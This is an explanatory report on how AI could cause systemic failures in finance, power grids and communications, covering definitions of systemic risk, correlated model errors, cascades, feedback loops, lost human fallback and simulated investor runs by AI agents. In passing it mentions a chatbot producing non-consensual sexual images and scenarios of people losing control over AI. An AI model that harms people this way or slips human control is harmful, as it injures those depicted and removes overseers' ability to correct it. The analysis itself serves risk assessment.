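# Low-probability systemic risks from AI in finance, infrastructure and communications: how to assess them and discuss them accurately

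## What is a systemic risk from AI, and when would it count as catastrophic?

In July 2024, a faulty update from a single supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world and interrupted work at airlines, banks and hospitals. That November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, wrote that two recent cases of faulty software had shown how problems at an outside supplier can hinder financial firms' operations.

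Systemic risk is the risk of this sort of failure, which impairs all or a large part of a system rather than only the component where it began. It matters most in services that most other activity depends on, such as payments, electricity, cloud computing and communications. Companies in all these sectors are building AI into their work, and thousands of organisations can end up using the same AI model at once, as they did CrowdStrike's software. The model may also make decisions, such as when to sell an asset or how to balance a power grid, so a fault in it can lead directly to a wrong action. No catastrophic failure caused by AI is on record, so anyone assessing the risk has to define what would count as catastrophic, then reason from smaller failures, experiments and similar systems.

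### Three definitions

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace its entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report, which a committee of central banks produced in 1990. The standard definition comes from a 2009 paper that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and two other international bodies prepared for the G20. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and trade of ordinary goods and services. Both conditions have to hold. The failure of one badly run bank is not systemic if its rivals take over its customers, nor is a fall in share prices that hurts only investors.

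Researchers who study complex systems and safety define systemic risk without reference to finance, focusing on how failures depend on one another. Hacker and colleagues collect several of these definitions. For Dirk Helbing, systemic risk is the risk of interdependent failures, or cascades, in a network of connected components. Ortwin Renn and colleagues add that the harm spreads to systems other than the one where it started. *Resilience* (2026) distinguishes an outside shock, such as an earthquake, from a collapse from within, in which a few failures grow through feedback. An engineer can use the strength of an earthquake and of the buildings to estimate what share of a city will survive, but measuring the risk of a collapse from within requires modelling the individual parts and their links. An earthquake that flattens a town is systemic in the sense of *Resilience* even if each building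 falls independently, whereas Helbing's definition seems to exclude it.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines systemic risk much more narrowly. Article 3(65) limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that use it. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among the possible effects. The 2026 amendments did not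 change the definition.

Suppose forty banks use the same small credit-scoring model, and an error in it makes them all stop lending to sound businesses in the same week. This is a systemic event under the financial definition, because a financial service breaks down and the real economy suffers. The AI Act would not classify it as systemic, because the model does only one job and is far less capable than the most advanced models. Conversely, a frontier model that gives substantial new help to someone making a biological weapon falls under one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies for general-purpose models. The financial definition does not cover this case, because the trouble starts outside the financial system.

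Hacker and colleagues think it was a mistake to tie the concept to the most advanced models. They consider three ways to read the word "specific". It could refer to a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, but older models pose those risks too, so very little would qualify. It could refer to any capability that the most advanced models have, including ones they share with lesser models, such as writing text, so much more would qualify. Under the third reading, a risk counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. They regard this reading as legally correct, though they would prefer a more open one. It excludes a danger that is equally great in both groups, and it may exclude a danger from a model that newer ones have overtaken, even if just as many people use that model as before.

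They propose defining systemic risk separately from deciding which companies should carry extra duties. A threshold for those duties can have good practical reasons, such as sparing small firms. Keeping the two questions separate seems right for essential services, where a less capable model in a critical position can do more harm than a highly capable one that few people depend on. The law still covers smaller systems despite the narrow definition, since the same article defines a "serious incident" for AI systems in general and includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

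Without a limit, a broad definition would count every financial crash of the coming decades as an AI risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) limits the term to risks that arise from the AI systems rather than from market structure at large. Under this definition, a crash that would have run the same course with human traders is systemic but does not count as a systemic risk from AI.

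### Four levels at which a failure can arise

Hacker and colleagues sort systemic risks from AI by whether the failure involves one model or several. At the single-model level, many organisations depend on one model or platform, a condition known as monoculture. Their example is a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would produce the same errors in hiring, lending and content moderation. At the multi-model level, different models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. In finance this can produce herding, in which many market participants make the same trade because they follow one another or the same signal. A firm that buys from two suppliers has some protection if one model fails, but much less if both models share the same flaw.

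The other two levels concern the model's surroundings. Model-platform risks arise when a company puts AI into a large online platform, where feedback can amplify the harm. Hacker and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Model-institution risks arise when AI becomes part of government, finance or law enforcement. For example, a crime-prediction system can learn the biases of past policing and direct patrols accordingly.

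The scheme is broad. Hacker and colleagues apply it to discrimination, false statements by chatbots and climate effects, none of which involves a service suddenly stopping. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes a useful distinction between sudden harm, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid, and slow erosion, such as the growth of political polarisation through social media. For sudden failures of essential services, the single-model and multi-model levels matter most, along with institutions that can no longer operate without their AI. However, the level at which a failure occurs does not indicate its severity. A fault in one widely used model may interrupt its users' work for an hour or stop a country's payments.

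### A ladder of severity

The severity of a failure depends at least on how many people it harms, how long it lasts, and whether recovery is possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes three levels of risk. Local risks harm thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and existential risks allow no recovery. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also has three levels for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and treats potential harm separately. Adding a national level is helpful for essential services. Grey and Segerie do not set durations, so those in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

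| Step | Scale | Duration | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | One service, city or region; up to hundreds of thousands of people harmed | Hours to days | Full, through ordinary repair |
| National disruption | An essential service across most of a country | Days to months | Full or nearly full, with emergency measures |
| Catastrophe | Many countries; about a tenth of the world's population | Months to generations | Possible, but slow and uncertain |
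| Permanent loss | Humanity's survival, its capacity for civilisation or its control over its future | No end | None |

An event can rank high on one dimension and low on others. On 3 September 2026, three competing AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, began having problems within about half an hour of one another. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* gives that figure for ChatGPT alone, and adds that Cursor, a programming tool that relies on models from several suppliers, blamed its own problems on the failures of Grok and Claude. The disruption was worldwide, but it belongs on the lowest step because all three chatbots were working again in under five hours, people recovered completely, and no power grid or payment system stopped.

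Grey and Segerie set the threshold for catastrophe at a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people. One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial systems, but only India and China have that many people, so an attack on any other country would normally fall short of the threshold. The threshold also counts people affected, not deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which they give as a historical example, killed 50 to 100 million, well under a tenth of the people then alive. A forecast of "catastrophe" is therefore hard to judge until its author names the harm, since losing a chatbot for a day would be a nuisance to a tenth of humanity, while losing electricity for a winter would be a disaster with few precedents.

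### From catastrophe to permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026), lists three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Widespread failure of electricity, communications or finance is none of these, a distinction that writers on AI risk sometimes leave out when they move from the collapse of infrastructure to the end of humanity in a sentence or two.

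For a hazardous process to end in extinction or permanent collapse, it must have real effects, those effects must spread, attempts to stop them must fail, the result must be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and survival or recovery must then fail too. Each stage needs its own evidence, because evidence for the early stages does not establish the later ones. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt even if present institutions disappeared. Even a collapse that lasted for centuries might be recoverable, so a long failure to recover would not show that the collapse was permanent.

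Sienicki and Sienicki put the point in the language of probability. Let C be a specified catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, E the event that at least one permanent endpoint occurs, and Q the probability of avoiding every endpoint once C has happened. Then

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q).

If, for illustration, the catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and Q were 99 per cent, the probability of both a catastrophe and a permanent loss would be 1 in 100,000. The total probability of E also includes P(E and not C), the probability of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. This probability could be high even if infrastructure collapse is unlikely. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to machines until they could no longer take them back.

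The argument is about the burden of proof and gives no reason to think that Q is high. Humanity has survived past disasters, but as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, this does not guarantee recovery from the next one. Containing a failure and repairing the damage may also depend on the same institutions and infrastructure, so a breakdown of power and communications together could lower Q just when it matters. The argument does rule out treating a blackout, however large, as proof of an existential threat.

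### Randomness, ignorance and the two meanings of "low probability"

The AI Act, like most technical writing, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability can be uncertain for two reasons. One is randomness, or aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in a system that people understand. The other is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the system itself. Somebody who rolls a fair die cannot predict the next number but knows that a six has a probability of one in six. If a stranger has weighted the die, that probability is unknown. A few hundred rolls would remove most of this ignorance, but the next number would still be random.

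The outages of September 2026 show how hard it can be to know whether failures in a real system are connected. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's failure, and SpaceX traced Grok's to a computing centre in Memphis, which suggests separate faults. Rediff's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude face outages; AWS also hit* also mentions signs of trouble at Amazon's cloud service, the kind of service that rival companies might share. But that evidence came from Downdetector, a site that tracks users' complaints, and users may blame the wrong company. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, so outsiders could not tell whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a hidden shared dependency.

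How often two services fail together depends on whether their faults are linked. Suppose each is down 1 per cent of the time. If their faults are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If everything that stops one also stops the other, the figure is 1 per cent, or about three and a half days a year. This hundredfold range comes from not knowing how the services are connected, rather than from chance, and an inspector with access to the companies' systems could narrow it.

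"Low probability" can mean that the probability has been measured and is small. For example, an electricity company with decades of records on thousands of transformers of one type knows how seldom they fail. The phrase can also mean merely that the probability is not known to be large. People call an event improbable in this sense because it has not happened and nobody has demonstrated a likely route to it. Darius and colleagues observe that the word "systemic" implies large consequences even where the event might not be very probable. However, they constructed their scenario of an AI-run grid to find possible failures, and there is no record from which to calculate a frequency.

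The two meanings call for different responses. The electricity company can decide how many spare transformers to keep, and one more failure will hardly change its estimate. When a probability is merely not known to be large, discovering a single shared supplier may raise the estimate many times over, so it makes sense to look for one before buying spares. A reader who sees only "0.01 per cent" cannot tell whether it came from forty years of records or from an assumption that two suppliers have nothing in common. Some methods keep the two meanings apart by reporting two numbers. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility measures how much remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it.

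## How could one fault in an AI system spread to a whole service?

A fault in an AI system can take down a whole service in at least four ways. Components that share the fault can fail together (common-mode failure). One failure can cause the next (a cascade). An automated system can react to its own effects faster than people can intervene. A service can also lose the staff and skills it would need to run without AI. All four mechanisms are older than AI. Each requires certain conditions, so an assessor can check whether a particular service meets them.

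### Common-mode failure

Engineers usually protect an important service with redundancy, meaning spare systems that can each do the whole job. Suppose a payment service has three such systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared weaknesses. It divides the failures of each system into those that strike it alone and those that strike every system at once. Beta (β) is the share of the second kind. If each of three systems fails with probability p, then

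P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. Sharing a tenth of their failures therefore makes total failure about a thousand times more likely than if the systems failed independently. A fourth system would cut the probability of total failure to one in a hundred million if all failures were independent, but the shared term would stay at one in a thousand.

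The beta-factor model is a simplification because a shared shock can hit only some components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) works with models that allow for this.

β is hard to estimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a checklist. An assessor grades eight features of the system from A (worst) to E (best), adds up the points for each grade and divides by 51,000. β is 0.3 if every feature gets the worst grade and 0.001 if every feature gets the best. All three payment systems would fail together on 3 days in 1,000 at the higher value and on about 1 day in 100,000 at the lower. Engineers have few records of redundant software failing together, so the grades rest largely on judgement, and most of the uncertainty about β comes from lack of knowledge rather than randomness.

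For AI, the closest evidence comes from tests of whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Across another 349 models, on questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Using one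 of these models to check the other would have given a firm almost no protection against errors that both made.

Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies together forecast the answers to 50 questions and were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy (70.2 per cent). If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. The measured correlation was 0.68, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

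However, models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't depend on each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of this correlation must come from the events themselves. Two people who give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because their identical forecasts are compared with the same results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a similar point about the difficulty of questions. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. But if four-fifths of the questions are easy for any model and the rest are too hard for any model, the figure is 100 per cent, though neither model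 depends on the other.

When two systems fail on the same case, the remedy depends on the reason. If the models share training data, a model trained on different data may help. If the case is too hard for every model, the backup has to work in another way, such as through a fixed rule or a person. None of these studies measures β directly, and they concern wrong answers rather than outages. Two models with very different errors can still run in the same data centre, where one outage could stop both.

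A common-mode failure can stop a service only if the components share a weakness, something triggers it in all of them at about the same time, and no different kind of backup is ready. CrowdStrike's update reached its customers' computers almost simultaneously, and a faulty file spread across Cloudflare's network in a similar way in November 2025. A supplier can prevent this by sending each update to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest. That works for a fault that shows up quickly, but not for one that has no effect until unusual market conditions or a heatwave trigger it everywhere.

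### Cascade

In a cascade, one component's failure overloads others, feeds them wrong information or cuts them off, even if the components share no weakness. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) describe the simplest model in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. Each failed component is a "parent" that causes a random number of "children", or further failures, in the next generation. The cascade ends when a generation has no failures.

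Let R be the average number of children per parent. One initial failure causes R failures on average, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The table gives this total for three values of R. The other columns assume that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many components each have a small chance of being affected.

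| R | Expected total failures | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Size beyond which the probability falls off steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 20,000 |

Even at an R of 0.99, more than a third of cascades stop at the first failure. The average cascade has 100 failures because a few grow very large. When R is close to 1, each generation is on average almost as large as the one before, so mostly chance determines whether a cascade dies out early, and those that don't can continue for a long time.

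According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), the probability of a cascade of size s is then roughly proportional to s^(−τ) × e^(−s/s*), with τ equal to 3/2 in the simplest case. The exponential factor makes cascades much larger than s* very rare, but s* grows without limit as R approaches 1. This leaves a heavy-tailed power law, under which cascades of size 10s or more are only about a third as likely as cascades of size s or more. If R exceeds 1, some cascades continue until they run out of components.

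An error can spread through AI systems that pass work to one another. Suppose one agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, sends a wrong result to three others, and each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it and making an error of its own. The first error then causes an average of 0.9 further errors, a number called R. If every later error spreads in the same way, the average chain has ten errors, including the first. A check that catches half of the errors lowers R to 0.45 and the average chain to 1.8 errors. The check has to detect errors that the agents miss, which is doubtful if it uses the same model.

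A failure can cascade only if components depend on one another, there is too little spare capacity to absorb the failure, and the links between components stay open while it spreads. Circuit breakers and limits on what one program may change in another can close those links.

### Why failures that occur together do not prove a cascade

Power line records show how easily outages with a shared cause can be mistaken for a cascade. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, studied 10,942 automatic line outages at a large North American utility over 14 years. They assigned outages less than an hour apart to the same cascade and started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent stopped in the first generation. R, the average number of outages in the next generation per outage,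 was 0.28 overall, 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with it.

The method counts any outage that follows another within the hour, whatever the cause. A storm that brings down five lines in forty minutes looks like a cascade even if no line affected any other. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The figure of 0.55 may therefore overstate how far failures spread through the network itself. They also found that two lines failed at nearly the same moment in 8.4 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.2 per cent expected if lines failed independently. In over half of these pairs, the lines met at a single point in the network. One likely explanation is that protective equipment disconnects both lines in response to certain single faults.

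To establish that a failure cascaded, an investigator has to trace how it spread, for example by finding in the logs that the first failure changed the load or data the second component received. Separating components stops a cascade but doesn't protect against a defect they all share.

An average R can also understate the risk of large cascades, so a low value is weak evidence that they will not happen. In the 14-year record, 0.7 per cent of cascades reached ten or more lines. With a constant R of 0.28 and a single line at the start, the branching model predicts about 0.04 per cent. Some of the gap arises because 12 per cent of the cascades began with more than one line, but R also seems to change during a cascade. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found from utility records that propagation increases as a cascade goes on, which makes sense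 if each outage weakens the remaining network. According to *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), blackout sizes in North America are heavy-tailed.

### Networks that depend on one another

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this kind of mutual dependence in an idealised case in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. They paired each node in one random network with a node in another, so that if either fails, both do. They then removed some nodes at random. Any node cut off from the main connected part of its network also fails, and so does its partner, which may cut off more nodes in the partner's network. This continues until no more nodes fail.

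A single random network keeps a large connected part as long as its surviving nodes have more than one link each on average. A pair of networks that depend on each other needs about 2.46. If every node starts with an average of four links, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before it falls apart, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses abruptly, from 31 per cent of its nodes working just before the threshold to practically none just beyond it. Highly connected hubs make a single network robust against random failures, but they weaken the pair because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

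The result is exact for the model, but real infrastructure differs from it in ways that can reverse the conclusion. When a power line fails, its power shifts to parallel lines that may be hundreds of miles away, so failures can spread beyond neighbouring lines. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) found only a mild correlation between measures based on the network's shape alone and the size of simulated blackouts.

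In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of mutual dependence by linking a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network that could measure overloads and order reductions in supply or demand. After 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random, more links between the networks made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could disable the communication nodes. More links did harm only when the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers attached to it, which Korkali and colleagues regard as far from normal engineering practice.

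For AI, this means that how equipment behaves after its controller fails matters more than the number of connections. A substation that holds its last safe setting when its AI controller stops responding resembles the favourable cases, while one that trips is closer to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

### Feedback faster than people can act

In feedback, unlike in a cascade, the effect returns to the system that produced it. An AI system acts, its action changes the conditions it measures, and it acts again on the new measurement. If each disturbance is smaller than the last, the disturbances fade. If each is 1% larger and the system responds once an hour, they take about three days to double in size, and somebody will probably notice. At 100 responses a second, they grow 2.7-fold in one second and about 21,000-fold in ten, before most operators could read an alarm and decide what to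 do.

A fault can spread to a whole service only if the AI system influences its own inputs, amplifies disturbances, and has permission to act without approval. The disturbance must also do harm before it reaches a limit, since no disturbance grows forever. Designers can make it reach a limit sooner by capping the size and rate of the system's actions or by pausing the system automatically when measurements leave a set range. Requiring human approval for each action would also break the feedback loop, but only works if the service can tolerate the delay.

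Several AI systems can also form an unstable feedback loop, even if each is stable alone. In the smart-grid scenario by Darius and colleagues, trading agents make electricity prices volatile by herding. In another part of the scenario, different kinds of agents interact and make prices chaotic. Using different models therefore does not guarantee stability, although it helps protect against failures caused by a shared fault. Both examples are hypothetical, and experiments on herding among AI traders have tested only one kind of loop.

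### Loss of fallback

The fourth mechanism turns an interruption into a long outage. A service stops only if the AI fails and the fallback fails as well, so

P(service stops) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the AI has failed).

Suppose an AI dispatching system fails on 1 day in 100, and the staff who take over cannot cope on 5 per cent of those days. The service therefore stops on 1 day in 2,000. The supplier then improves the system so that it fails on only 1 day in 1,000. The staff now get a tenth of the practice, some of them leave, and eventually they cannot cope on half of the days when the system fails. The service still stops on 1 day in 2,000, even though the AI is ten times more reliable, and each stoppage may last longer because fewer people know how to end it.

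In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest task, stepping in when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need. Even ten experienced clerks cannot process by hand what a machine did at a thousand times their speed, and they can do nothing if the paper forms or the old software are gone.

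This mechanism operates only where people have lost the ability to work without AI. Regular drills under realistic load can preserve and measure that ability, but they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A second AI model is a weaker fallback than it appears if it makes the same errors as the first.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning they have little slack, few substitutes and steps that follow one another too quickly to stop. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from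 the structure of the system.

Perrow thought that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling well, because the first calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise and the second calls for strict central procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that did dangerous work but had very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and US aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by changing how they worked as conditions changed. Carrier crews followed rank in routine work, but in tense moments authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. The crews trained constantly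 and treated small errors as warnings.

Accident counts cannot settle the matter for either side. A good record may be luck, as Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) after finding many near-accidents in the history of US nuclear weapons. Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, so decades without one do not refute it. The Berkeley studies do show that high reliability requires technology that people know well, long experience of minor failures, and staff who can see what is going wrong. A bank that rents a model from a supplier that may replace it within months has little of this. For such users, loosening the coupling with delays, limits and a working manual alternative seems safer than relying on the organisation's skill.

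### What AI changes

Much of the danger is ordinary software risk. Bad updates, overloaded servers and dependence on a single supplier can stop a service whether or not it uses AI, and the same precautions apply.

Shared models add a kind of dependence that is harder to find. A company can list the software and data centres it uses, but no such list would have revealed that the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes. Faults in language models are also harder to remove than faults in conventional programs. Engineers can often trace a conventional program's failure to particular lines of code and work out which inputs trigger it. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so engineers who correct one bad answer may not know which similar inputs still produce bad answers. Autonomous action leaves less chance to stop an error before it causes harm. A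 person can reject a model's bad advice, but an agent with permission to sell assets or switch equipment can act before anyone reviews its decision.

AI can also weaken each of the four mechanisms. A model that monitors equipment may detect a fault before the component fails, which lowers p, or isolate a failed component quickly, which lowers R. AI can run the simulators that staff use to practise manual operation. The study by Korkali and colleagues did not involve AI, but its communication network shows how much fast measurement and control can help to stop a cascade.

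Such gains can come with a rise in β. In the earlier example, each of the three payment systems fails on 1 per cent of days. If 2 per cent of those failures are shared, all three fail together on about 1 day in 5,000. Installing the same AI fault detector in all three might halve each system's failures, to 0.5 per cent of days, but raise the shared proportion to 10 per cent, because a blind spot in the detector affects every system. They would then fail together on 1 day in 2,000, although testing each system separately would show only the improvement.

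## Could AI cause or worsen a financial crisis?

A financial crisis is a breakdown of lending, payments or trading that damages the rest of the economy. Crises usually begin with ordinary problems, such as bad loans or falling prices, and grow because investors and lenders all react at once. AI could cause the initial problem, or it could change how firms react to one that would have happened anyway. Research so far is mainly about how AI could change firms' reactions.

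### Where AI meets older weaknesses

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. It starts from five weaknesses that make finance fragile whatever technology it uses, then examines which features of AI could make each one worse.

| Weakness | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
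|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank or fund promises quick repayment but holds assets that take time to sell | Users discover a flaw in a popular model and rush to undo the positions they took on its advice |
| Common exposures | Many firms would lose from the same event | Similar models lead firms into similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | One firm's losses pass to the firms it deals with | A few AI suppliers become hubs on which many firms depend |
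| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers can provide a critical service | A firm cannot quickly or cheaply replace an AI supplier that fails |
| Leverage | Firms invest borrowed money, which magnifies their losses | Models react to a shock in the same way, so indebted firms all sell together |

The full grid has eleven existing features of AI and two hypothetical ones, the loss of human control and complete dependence on AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems bears on all five weaknesses. The concentration of suppliers and the similarity of models each bear on four.

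The grid records only whether a link could exist. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two links may be more dangerous than one with four, so counting links does not measure the risk. They also point out that uniformity in finance is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers hold more than half of the market for risk-management software. Assessments therefore need to measure how much AI adds to this existing uniformity.

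### From similar models to a fire sale

Cecchetti and colleagues describe in words how similar models could lead to a crisis. Invented figures make the chain easier to follow.

Suppose twenty investment funds use AI tools built on the same model to choose corporate bonds. The tools produce similar ratings, so each fund buys $1 billion of the same bonds, using $800 million of borrowed money. No fund knows what the others hold. Then bad news causes the bonds' price to fall by 1 per cent.

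Each fund loses $10 million, which reduces its own money from $200 million to $190 million. Its lenders let it owe at most four times its own money, so it has to sell $40 million of bonds to repay debt. Together the twenty funds sell $800 million. If every $1 billion of sales pushes the price down by 1 per cent, the price falls by another 0.8 per cent, and the funds have to sell again. Each fall is four-fifths of the one before, so the total fall is about 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 per cent. The same calculation applies to a cascade in which each failure causes 0.8 more.

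With ten funds instead of twenty, the total fall would be about 1.7 per cent. With twenty-five, each fall would be as large as the last, and the selling would continue until somebody else bought. The three cases have the same news and the same debts per fund, and differ only in how many funds hold the same bonds. No fund can find that number in its own accounts.

The losses can then spread beyond the funds. If investors can withdraw their money on demand, some will, and the funds will have to sell more bonds. Banks that hold the same bonds lose money too. If they respond by lending less to businesses, the damage reaches the real economy and the event meets the financial definition of systemic risk.

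Forced sales by indebted investors worsened earlier crises that did not involve AI. In this example, AI matters mainly at the start, when it leads the funds to buy the same bonds. The evidence for that step is indirect, because the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found were in answers to multiple-choice questions, not in investment decisions. The sequence also stops if the funds borrow less, or if investors with a different view buy when the price drops.

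### A run by two kinds of AI investor

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied investor withdrawals by replacing the investors in a standard model of a fund with AI agents. It is a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper and gives the authors' views, not the bank's.

Fifty investors each own one share of the fund, and thirty of them can choose whether to redeem it, meaning to cash it in early. An investor who redeems receives 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay this, because it is selling in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

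(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, compared with 1 for redeeming. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, staying pays only 0.79. Staying and redeeming pay the same when exactly 20 others redeem, so the right decision depends on what an investor expects the others to do. In theory, everybody should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, a run can happen simply because investors expect one.

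Anand and colleagues tried two kinds of AI as investors. The first kind was Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, keeping a running score for each action and usually taking the one with the higher score. Thirty of these trained over 500,000 rounds. The second kind was a language model, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Thirty separate copies of it each read a description of the game and reasoned about what to do.

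Both kinds matched the theory when the economy was clearly weak or strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56. The language models split, although all had received the same instructions. Some predicted that the others would stay, some predicted that they would redeem, and some treated the two as equally likely.

The researchers then added default risk by having the fund pay 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a steady return. The average return was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its behaviour. The language models' behaviour hardly changed, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, staying would have paid an average of 1.60 if everyone had stayed, and 1.05 even if everyone else had left, yet these investors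 redeemed for 1.

Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, the algorithm updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Suppose the score for staying has reached its correct value of 1.60. A default pays nothing, so each one cuts the score by a tenth, and five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, any five rounds have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all ending in default, so such a run is almost inevitable in long training. The algorithm then chooses to redeem, and while it redeems, it gets no new evidence that staying usually pays. It still tries a random action occasionally, but less often as training continues. Each investor that leaves also lowers the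 payoff for those that stay.

Changes to the set-up support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the investors started staying invested when θ was about 0.2 lower. Slower learning delayed the run. When the fund could also run out of cash, the investors kept redeeming until θ was about 0.95.

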